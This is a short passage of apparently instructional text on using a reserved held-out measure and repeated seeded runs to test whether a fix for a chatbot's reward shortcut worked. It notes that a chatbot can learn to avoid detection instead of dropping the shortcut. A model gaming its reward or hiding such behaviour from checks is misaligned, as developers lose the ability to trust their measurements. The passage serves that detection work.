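The reserved measure also shows whether a remedy worked. The developer can start two runs from the checkpoint before the shortcut appeared, one with the remedy and one without, and repeat both with at least three random seeds. If the measure in the reward improves but the reserved measure doesn't, the chatbot has probably learned to avoid detection. Before either run, it's worth scoring the fixed-reply chatbots under the new reward, since a remedy that still gives them high scores is unlikely to help.

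A reserved measure becomes somewhat less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or adjust a penalty. Choosing the best of 20 versions favours those that the measure happens to score too highly, although this selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure in training. If the budget allows, the developer should keep a second measure, preferably one that involves people, for testing only the finished chatbot.
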